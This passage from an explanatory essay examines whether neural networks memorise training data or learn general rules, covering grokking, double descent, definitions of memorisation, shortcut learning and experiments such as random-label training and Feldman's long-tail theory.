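# Grokking, double descent and whether neural networks memorise their data or find general rules

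## The claim and the background it needs

Grokking and double descent are two patterns seen in neural networks, the kind of computer program behind current image recognisers and chatbots. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but starts to get new ones right only much later in training. In double descent, the error on new examples falls as a network grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit all its training examples, and then falls again as it grows further. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named grokking in *Grokking*. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the double descent curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

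Both patterns bear on why many networks do well on new examples even though they often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, enough to store every example. A popular answer is that a network which could memorise its data tends to learn a general rule instead, and that this tendency grows with the size of the network. Whether this is true depends on which part of the answer one means, and explaining the parts requires some terms.

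### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters. An image recogniser, for example, takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label.

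The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. Each step works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates these directions from a small random batch of examples at each step.

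A low training loss is only a means. What people want is generalisation, meaning right answers on inputs outside the training data. To measure it, researchers set some examples aside as a held-out test set, which plays no part in the training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the standard formalism. Let *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) be the fraction of the training examples *S* that a trained network *h* gets wrong, and let *L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) be the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, where the fresh example comes from the same source *D* as the training data. The generalisation gap is then

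|*L*<sub>D</sub>(*h*) − *L*<sub>S</sub>(*h*)|.

Nobody can compute *L*<sub>D</sub> directly, so researchers use the error on the test set to estimate it. A network overfits when it fits the accidents of its training examples, such as a few mislabelled pictures, at the expense of accuracy on new examples, which makes the gap large.

Weight decay is a common precaution against overfitting. It penalises large parameters throughout training, usually by shrinking every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if its size keeps helping to lower the loss. The parameter norm measures the overall size of the parameters and is the square root of the sum of their squares.

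That leaves inductive bias, which is whatever makes training pick one solution among the many that fit the data equally well. A toy case shows why there has to be one. Suppose a model predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. The parameters (5, 0) fit this example perfectly, as do (1, 2) and infinitely many other pairs. On a new input (2, 1), the model predicts 10 with the first pair and 4 with the second, and the training data doesn't determine which is right.

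Gradient descent still leads to one particular perfect fit. Every step changes the two parameters in proportion to the inputs, 1 to 2, so a run that starts from (0, 0) can only end at (1, 2). This is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, about 2.24 compared with 5 for the other pair. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) derive the general version in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. When a linear model has at least as many parameters as examples, stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit reaches the one with minimum norm, even though nobody programmed that preference into the procedure. The derivation covers only linear models, so it doesn't apply to deep networks.

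### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of generalisation is based on the whole set of functions that a learning method could return. If that set is too restricted to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. A network with more parameters than examples does not seem restricted in this way. The classical explanation would still apply if gradient descent reached only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the network can express.

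Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held out. After the change, one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". The new labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. They trained several standard networks on this data, using the same training settings as for the true labels, with weight decay and similar aids switched off.

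| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image-recognition design) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (older image-recognition design) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
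| Plain network, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing scores 10% here, so the networks in the last column learned nothing that helped them classify new photographs. They still fitted the scrambled training labels almost without error, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network got 95.20% of the random training labels right and 0.11% of the test images, where guessing scores 0.1%. With true labels and no aids, the same design reached 59.80% on the test set.

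Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with pure noise, and the networks fitted that too. The fit began to improve sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs. They guessed that this was because noise images differ from one another more than two pictures of frogs do, which makes them easier to tell apart and label one by one.

The same work proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. For 50,000 images at the resolution used (28 by 28 pixels in three colours), that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table, so perhaps the results should not have been surprising in theory. But the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, and the experiment showed that ordinary gradient descent finds them easily.

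This rules out explanations based on a guarantee about the generalisation gap that depends on the network and the training method but not on the labels. Any such guarantee has to cover the random-label runs, where the training error is zero and the test error is about 90%, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. With the true labels, a guarantee that loose ensures almost nothing. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the set of functions these networks can learn is not simple, even counting only the functions that training actually reaches.

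The experiment proves that networks could memorise real data, but not that they do. All four networks in the table can memorise the training labels more or less completely, yet their test accuracy on true labels ranges from about 50% to about 86%, and the network with the most parameters is near the bottom. The ability to memorise therefore cannot by itself explain what a network learns.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the usual precautions against overfitting explain why networks generalise, by training networks with and without them. When the training images were left unaltered, the small Inception network scored 86.03% on the test set with weight decay and 85.75% without it. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images helped more, raising the score without weight decay to 89.31%. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorising. The Inception network and the plain networks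 still fitted random labels with it switched on, though AlexNet did not. So these precautions improve generalisation somewhat, but the networks generalise without them.

In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues scrambled each label with some probability, which they raised in stages from zero to one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every stage, including the wrong labels, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. Memorising and learning something general are therefore compatible, since at the intermediate stages the same network had learned the pattern left in the data and stored the exceptions to it.

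"Pure memorisation" is something of an idealisation, because even a network trained on completely random labels learns more than a list of stored answers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised.

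The random-label experiment prompted a large research effort. Several years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise, and in August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues wrote of an explanatory gap.

### The claim in four parts

If many solutions fit the training data perfectly and some of them are useless on new data, we need to explain why training reaches one solution rather than another. Grokking and double descent both seem to show this selection happening. In grokking, the network fits its training data long before it generalises, so the need to fit the data cannot explain the late improvement. In double descent, the networks past the peak in test error all fit their training data perfectly, yet the larger ones do better on new data.

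The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, which is the model size or length of training at which the network first fits its training data perfectly. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the double descent curve can appear over training time as well as model size. This makes it similar to grokking, and *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) proposes that the same dynamics produce both.

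A memorising solution is a setting of the network's parameters that gives right answers on the training examples by storing them, and fails on new ones. A general rule is a computation that also gives right answers on new inputs and takes less information to specify than the stored examples. For addition on a clock with 97 hours, the full table has 9,409 entries, but the rule fits in one line: add the two numbers, and subtract 97 if the result is 97 or more. A network trained on half of the table can fill in the other half if it computes the rule, but not if it has only stored the entries it was trained on.

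The claim then comes apart into four:

- (a) Networks that are able to memorise their training data often reach a general rule.
- (b) During training, the general rule can displace memorised answers.
- (c) Past the interpolation threshold, larger networks do better because they find simpler functions.
- (d) As models grow, general rules increasingly replace memorisation.

One can accept some of these parts and reject others, though people tend to treat them as a single claim. Part (a) is only about the network at the end of training. It could be true even if (b) were false, for instance if networks learned the rule from the start and never went through a memorising stage. The 85.75% in the table is some support for (a), since stored answers could not produce that score on new photographs. But a good score does not show whether the network computes anything that deserves to be called a rule.

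Part (c) combines an observation, that larger networks do better past the threshold, with an explanation, that they do so because of simplicity. The observation could be correct even if the explanation is wrong, because larger networks might do better for some other reason.

Part (d) is the strongest part of the claim. It covers models in general, including language models that never fit their training text perfectly, whereas (c) compares only networks that all fit the same data perfectly. Because (d) also uses the word "replace", a larger model that had learned more rules and *also* stored more of its training data would count against it. The results with partly scrambled labels show that a network can do both at once.

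Belkin and colleagues proposed part (c) together with the double descent curve, arguing that a larger class of functions contains smoother functions that fit the data perfectly. Evan Hubinger, who writes about AI safety, took up the idea in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. He put it more bluntly in a December 2019 follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*: "larger models can actually be simpler than smaller models". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, also explains double descent as the result of combining a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues find some preference of this kind in most of the recent explanations they review.

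Careful statements of part (d) are harder to find. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) comes close with its hypothesis that networks favour simple fits to their data, and that bigger networks favour them more strongly, but this concerns simplicity, not how much a model has stored. Strad, a recent graduate who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the more direct, popular version, writing that models clearly do tend to learn concepts that help them generalise, "especially as their size increases", and offering grokking as an illustration. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an explainer on grokking by Google researchers, is more guarded. It asks whether more complex models also generalise suddenly after longer training, and allows that large language models might only be repeating memorised pieces of their training text.

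## Memorising, learning a rule and taking a shortcut

Parts (a), (b) and (d) of the claim all contrast general rules with memorised answers, so testing them requires a way to tell which a network is using, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some cases count as memorisation under one common definition but not another, and the word "shortcut" has two nearly opposite meanings.

### Three definitions of memorisation

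Language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The usual test of what they have memorised is extraction. A researcher gives the model the opening of a text from its training data, and counts the text as memorised if the model continues it word for word. The test is easy to run, since it needs only the finished model and the text. But Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a match doesn't prove memorisation, because the right prompt can get a model to output almost any string, and a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, cite the further problem that language models sometimes complete verbatim a text that was never in their training data. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model that has stored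 nearly all of a passage but gets one word wrong will fail it.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares what happens with and without the example. Let *A* be the training procedure, *S* the training set, and *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> the input and label of example *i*. The memorisation score of the example is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub>, with *h* trained on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = *y*<sub>i</sub>, with *h* trained on *S* without example *i*].

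The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, including the random starting parameters. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. Suppose someone trains 100 networks on a set of photographs that includes a certain picture, and another 100 on the same set without it.

| Picture and its label | Networks that give this label, trained with the picture | Networks that give this label, trained without it | Score |
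|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog, "frog" | 99 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.02 |
| Frog seen from below through glass, "frog" | 96 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary frog, "truck" by mistake | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.94 |

The ordinary frog scores close to zero because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other frogs in the training set. The odd frog and the mislabelled frog both count as memorised, but only the odd one is likely to help the model label new pictures.

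Feldman shows that the score, averaged over examples and datasets, equals the expected generalisation gap. The Inception network that fitted all of its random labels and got about 10% of the test images right would therefore have an average score of about 0.9.

The score describes a training procedure and a dataset, so it doesn't show what one particular network has stored. Duplicates can also make it misleading. If the training set holds two copies of the odd frog, removing one changes little, and the score falls towards zero even though the networks may have stored the picture. Estimating the score with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of 50,000 examples takes about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by training each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every example is present in some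 runs and absent from others.

Morris and colleagues instead count bits. They call their quantity unintended memorisation, meaning the information that a model holds about a text beyond what a reference model of the true distribution supplies. Write *H*(*x* | θ) for the length in bits of the shortest description of a text *x*, given a reference model θ. If θ̂ is the trained model, its unintended memorisation of *x* is

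*H*(*x* | θ) − *H*(*x* | θ, θ̂).

Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so the researchers estimate it from the models' predictions. A text with probability *p* under a model takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to encode. Suppose the reference gives a sentence a probability of 2<sup>−40</sup> and the trained model gives it 2<sup>−10</sup>. The sentence takes 40 bits with the reference alone and 10 with both, so the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model gives the sentence a lower probability than the reference does, the estimate is zero.

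This works for a single model and a single text, and it detects partial memorisation. Morris and colleagues also use it to measure how much a model can memorise in total. Its weak point is the reference, because nobody has the true distribution of English text. They instead used a larger model of the same family, trained on a much larger collection that included the smaller model's training data. If the reference has also memorised a passage, the method treats that passage as general knowledge and the estimate is too low. The estimate would be too high if the trained model had a skill that the reference lacks, because that skill would count as memorisation.

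### Two meanings of "shortcut"

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for a computation that replaces a longer one. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. If *q*<sub>t</sub> is the state after symbol σ<sub>t</sub>, then *q*<sub>t</sub> = δ(*q*<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>) for some fixed table δ. For example, a light switch is an automaton if each 1 flips it and each 0 leaves it alone. The obvious way to find the state after *T* symbols is to make *T* updates, one after another. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than *T*.

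Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a way to get the same states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than *T*. For the light switch, a network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that roughly log *T* layers are enough for any automaton. The network works out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of each group of four, and so on, so 100 symbols take about seven rounds.

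A shortcut of this kind can be correct on every input. It takes few steps, but it isn't necessarily short to specify. The literal definition even includes a lookup table of every possible sequence, since looking up an answer takes very few layers. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by also limiting the width of the layers.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them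 by position instead of shape.

This also happens in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A misleading shortcut, in this sense, is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change.

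The stars and moons example shows how a lookup table, a misleading shortcut and a general rule differ. The scores below are idealised, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Training pictures | Held-out pictures, same arrangement | Shifted pictures, shapes in other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table: store each training picture, guess on the rest | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Misleading shortcut: go by the corner | 100% | 100% | 50% |
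| General rule: go by the shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test on held-out data from the same source exposes a lookup table but can't distinguish the general rule from a shortcut, and the test curves in double descent and grokking usually come from such data. Passing one shifted test doesn't prove that a network has found the general rule. The moons in this dataset are smaller than the stars, so a network could also tell them apart by counting white pixels. This would still work if the shapes were moved but fail if their sizes changed.

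The two meanings can overlap in a single network. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols, for 19 different automata. The networks saw at most a million sequences, and the light switch alone has 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, so a lookup table of whole sequences could not have worked. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got over 99% right on new sequences of the same kind. But on the light switch, accuracy dropped when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

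According to Liu and colleagues, the networks count the 1s correctly but learn separately, for each total, whether it is odd or even. A random sequence of 100 symbols nearly always has between 30 and 70 1s, so the networks get almost no practice with a total of 85. The compact computation contains a small lookup table, and outside the usual range of totals it acts as a misleading shortcut. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, made no errors on the same tests. Liu and colleagues also got transformers to pass the tests by training them to write out the intermediate states and rely mostly on recent symbols.

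### Hard cases

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and supplies the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that reproduces the 31 digits passes the extraction test whether it stored them or calculated them. Feldman's score can distinguish the two cases if the number appears nowhere else in the training data, because a model that can calculate would get it right even if trained without that text. If the number is on a hundred other pages, the score is close to zero even for a model that has merely stored the digits, because it could still learn them from the other pages.

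The amount of unintended memorisation depends on the reference model. Thirty-one random digits take about 103 bits to write down, so if the reference model can't do arithmetic, a trained model that knows the digits of 2<sup>100</sup> has about 103 bits of unintended memorisation. If the reference model can calculate 2<sup>100</sup>, the answer takes almost no bits to begin with, so the measured memorisation is near zero however the trained model gets the digits. None of the definitions takes into account how the model arrives at the answer. Researchers can investigate that by asking the model for less familiar powers or examining its internal computation.

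Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how this changed the probabilities of the two answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, about 200 neurons (single units) in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, were enough to get the right answers.

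Ninety-one percent of these neurons responded to a pattern that a person can describe. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single input, such as whether the first number is even. No neuron determines the answer 158 by itself, but their small contributions add up until 158 has the highest score. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that matched the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

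They call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between memorisation and an algorithm. It is much more compact than a table of every pair of numbers up to 1,000, but unlike column subtraction, it sometimes goes wrong, mainly when the heuristics contribute too weakly to the right answer. A model can therefore do better than a lookup table without learning the general rule. The researchers defined the patterns by eye, and the models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the separate digits that column subtraction needs. Both may have affected the result.

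Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism. They used Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from different stages of training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, the heuristics already accounted for most of the correct answers, and more developed gradually after that. So part (b), in which a rule displaces memorised answers, doesn't describe how this model got better at arithmetic after that step, though what happened earlier is unknown.

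Du and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that required them to learn a rule and also memorise exceptions to it. The training data was 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and 5% of the sums were given a wrong answer that differed from the true one in every digit. By the end of training, the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right. They had learned the rule first, and by step 4,000 they gave the true answer to almost every sum with a wrong label, although they had never been shown those answers. They began to reproduce the wrong labels only after step 5,000.

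After that, the network still computed the true answers but then overwrote them. Du and colleagues decoded the first digit of the answer from each layer of a fully trained four-layer network. On the sums with wrong labels, the next-to-last layer gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

The label for 3536 + 4028 was 6108, although the correct answer is 7564. Before memorisation, one neuron was active for totals from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. It largely kept this pattern afterwards, but its activity on 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' earlier activity, the network stopped giving most of the wrong answers it had memorised and still got new sums right.

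The wrong labels would score close to 1 by Feldman's definition, since no network would produce 6108 without having seen it. Yet the network also applies the rule to the same sum, so a network can both memorise an answer and use a rule, even for a single example. These were small networks with few wrong labels, and larger ones may behave differently. Du and colleagues also point out that grokking runs in the opposite order, with memorisation first.

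### Patterns before noise

Earlier experiments with images showed the same order that Du and colleagues found. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then declined as they fitted the random labels.

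They also trained networks from 100 random starts and checked which examples each one got right after a single pass through the data. With real data, the networks got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise, the examples differed much less in how often the networks got them right. If networks simply stored each example, all examples should be about equally hard, so the result suggests that networks use patterns that real examples share.

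Arpit and colleagues define "memorisation" as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and they argue that one can limit it with little harm to generalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked best. With suitable settings, it made the networks much worse at fitting random labels without lowering their accuracy on real data.

They also found that on MNIST with some noisy examples mixed in, the best held-out accuracy required a larger network than on real data alone. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the real ones. If so, a larger network can do better without memorising less, because its memorisation does less harm. The evidence is mixed, however, since they saw no such effect for random labels on CIFAR-10.

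### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Feldman argues that the best achievable accuracy often requires memorisation. Real data contains many rare types of example. Pictures of birds, for instance, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings, and most of these combinations are rare. Some will appear exactly once in the training set. If a network can't work out the label of such a picture from the rest of the data, it can only label the picture correctly by memorising it.

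How much a learner gains by memorising a single example depends on how common that type of picture is. With 50,000 training pictures, a type that makes up one in 50,000 of all pictures will often appear once, and memorising its label helps with every later picture of that type. A type that makes up one in five million might also appear once by chance, but memorising it gains almost nothing. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so to memorise the useful ones it has to memorise the useless ones too, including some mislabelled examples.

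Feldman turns this into a formula. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type, the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once is

τ<sub>1</sub> = E[α<sup>2</sup>(1 − α)<sup>n−1</sup>] / E[α(1 − α)<sup>n−1</sup>].

Each one-off example that a learner fails to fit adds at least τ<sub>1</sub> to the gap between its expected error and that of the best possible learner. For example, Feldman draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the *i*-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/*n*. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't memorise the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

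The argument holds only if many types have a frequency of around 1/*n* and the learner can't predict their labels from other types. When a simple rule covers every case, as in addition, the second condition fails and memorisation doesn't help. The labels also have to be mostly right. A learner does better if it doesn't fit a mislabelled frog among thousands of ordinary frogs, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

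Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost much of their ability to fit noise but did no worse on real data. This seems to contradict Feldman, who replies that almost all of these networks still fitted the real training set nearly perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. A gap that large means that they had memorised many labels. Only two of the precautions left the networks slightly short of fitting the real training data, and with those two, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit noise.

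Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. So the memorised examples helped test accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

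The theory also predicts that memorising an example helps with the few test images that resemble it. In CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. Retraining without the training images from these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from about 72% to 45%. Some of this is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs they found across the datasets were weaker, and most of these were similar-looking images from different sources. In MNIST, where the images vary much less, they found only 35 pairs.

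*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the same kind of test to language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts work on language as further support for the theory. If the theory is right, part (d) of the claim is doubtful for data with many rare cases, because a model that replaced its memorised answers with general rules would lose accuracy on those cases. Feldman and Zhang also conclude that methods that limit memorisation, including model compression, are likely to reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups.

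## Double descent

If Feldman is right, a network sometimes has to memorise to do well. Statisticians traditionally advised nearly the opposite, that a model large enough to fit its training data perfectly will usually do badly on new data. Double descent shows where this advice holds and where it fails. It is also the main evidence for part (c) of the claim, that past the interpolation threshold larger networks do better because they find simpler functions.

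### The classical curve

The traditional advice comes from splitting a model's error into parts. Let *f*(*x*) be the true average answer for an input *x*, with real answers *y* scattered around it with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and let *ĥ*(*x*) be the prediction of a model trained on a random sample. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, give the standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

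E[(*y* − *ĥ*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] = (*f*(*x*) − E[*ĥ*(*x*)])<sup>2</sup> + E[(*ĥ*(*x*) − E[*ĥ*(*x*)])<sup>2</sup>] + σ<sup>2</sup>.

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and noise that no model can remove. Bias is how far the average prediction, taken over many possible training samples, is from the true value. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another.

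Suppose the true answer is 10. A rigid model, trained on three different samples, predicts 6, 7 and 8. The average is 7, so the squared bias is 9, and the variance is about 0.7. A flexible model predicts 4, 10 and 16. It has no bias, but its variance is 24, so its total error is larger.

The classical argument is that bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. The best model is at the bottom of the U, and a model that fits its training data perfectly is far up the right-hand side. The decomposition of test error into bias and variance is an identity that holds for any model. But the U-shape also requires variance to keep rising, which it stops doing past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data perfectly.

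### Past the point of perfect fit

To see what happens there, Belkin and colleagues needed models whose size they could increase gradually from below the threshold to above it, so they used two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the first layer. Training only sets the coefficients that combine the outputs of the *N* hidden units, so it amounts to linear regression with *N* random features. When many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

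They trained these models on 10,000 of the MNIST digits. The test error followed the classical U until *N* reached 10,000, where the model has just enough coefficients to fit every example. At that point the model could not classify new digits at all. With more units the error dropped steeply, eventually below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many units. They found the same shape on other images, on speech and on newsgroup posts.

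The norm of the coefficients also peaked at the threshold and then fell. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, a model with 40 random units had a norm of about 695 and one with 4,000 units had a norm of about 159 (after a correction for the number of units). The larger model also produced a visibly smoother curve. Belkin and colleagues base their argument about simplicity on this pattern.

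They also trained all the weights of ordinary two-layer networks on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, each network had 40,000 numbers to fit, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks are hard to train reliably, so below this threshold they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this step, the results varied much more between runs, but the peak remained.

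Belkin and colleagues popularised the curve but were not the first to see it. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work from 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why people overlooked it. Classical statistics mostly works with a small, fixed set of features. The peak is narrow, so testing only a few widely spaced model sizes can miss it. And practitioners usually stop training when the test error stops improving, which tends to hide the peak.

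### Size, training time and data in modern networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the effect in the kinds of network used in practice. They trained convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and an 18-layer design called ResNet18, varying the width of the layers from very narrow to wider than standard. They also trained transformers to translate from German to English and from English to French. To add label noise, they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels and kept those labels throughout training. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, which is far longer than usual.

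Whether a peak appeared depended heavily on the labels.

| Data | Network | Wrong labels | Peak as the network grows | Peak as training goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
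| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer convolutional | None | Yes | No |
| Translation (German to English, English to French) | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did show a peak without wrong labels when Nakkiran and colleagues trained them with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

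The last column follows a single network through training. A large ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels first improves on test images, then gets worse as it nears fitting its training set, then improves again. With 10% wrong labels, the final error can be lower than the first minimum. A medium-sized network, which barely fits the data by the end, has a test error that follows the classical U-shaped curve, so it does best if training stops early. A very small network keeps improving slowly. No network in the table showed a peak in test error during training when all its labels were right, which matters for attempts to explain grokking in the same way.

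To cover size and training time with one idea, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure *T*. It is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(*T*) = max { *n* : E[training error of *T* on *n* examples] ≤ ε },

with ε set to 0.1 in practice. Suppose a certain network, trained for 100 epochs, can fit 30,000 examples but no more. On a training set of 50,000, it is below the threshold. A wider network would have a higher effective complexity, and so would the same network after 1,000 epochs. Their hypothesis is that raising this number lowers the test error when it is well below or well above *n*, and can do either when it is close to *n*.

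The hypothesis is imprecise, since nobody has specified what counts as "close", but it is testable. It predicts that anything that makes the training set harder to fit should move the peak towards larger networks. Wrong labels, randomly cropped copies of the images and additional examples all moved the peak in that direction.

Adding training examples can make a network perform worse. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000. The larger dataset lowers the error curve overall but also shifts its peak towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak with 4,000 pairs can be at the peak with 18,000. On CIFAR-10, four times as many images brought no improvement for a range of network sizes.

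### A case that can be solved exactly

Double descent occurs in linear models as well as deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* shows the double descent curve for a ResNet18 and a linear model side by side. In a blog post on their work, Nakkiran and colleagues use gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000, which is linear in its coefficients. The fitted polynomial passes through every training point and still stays close to the true function.

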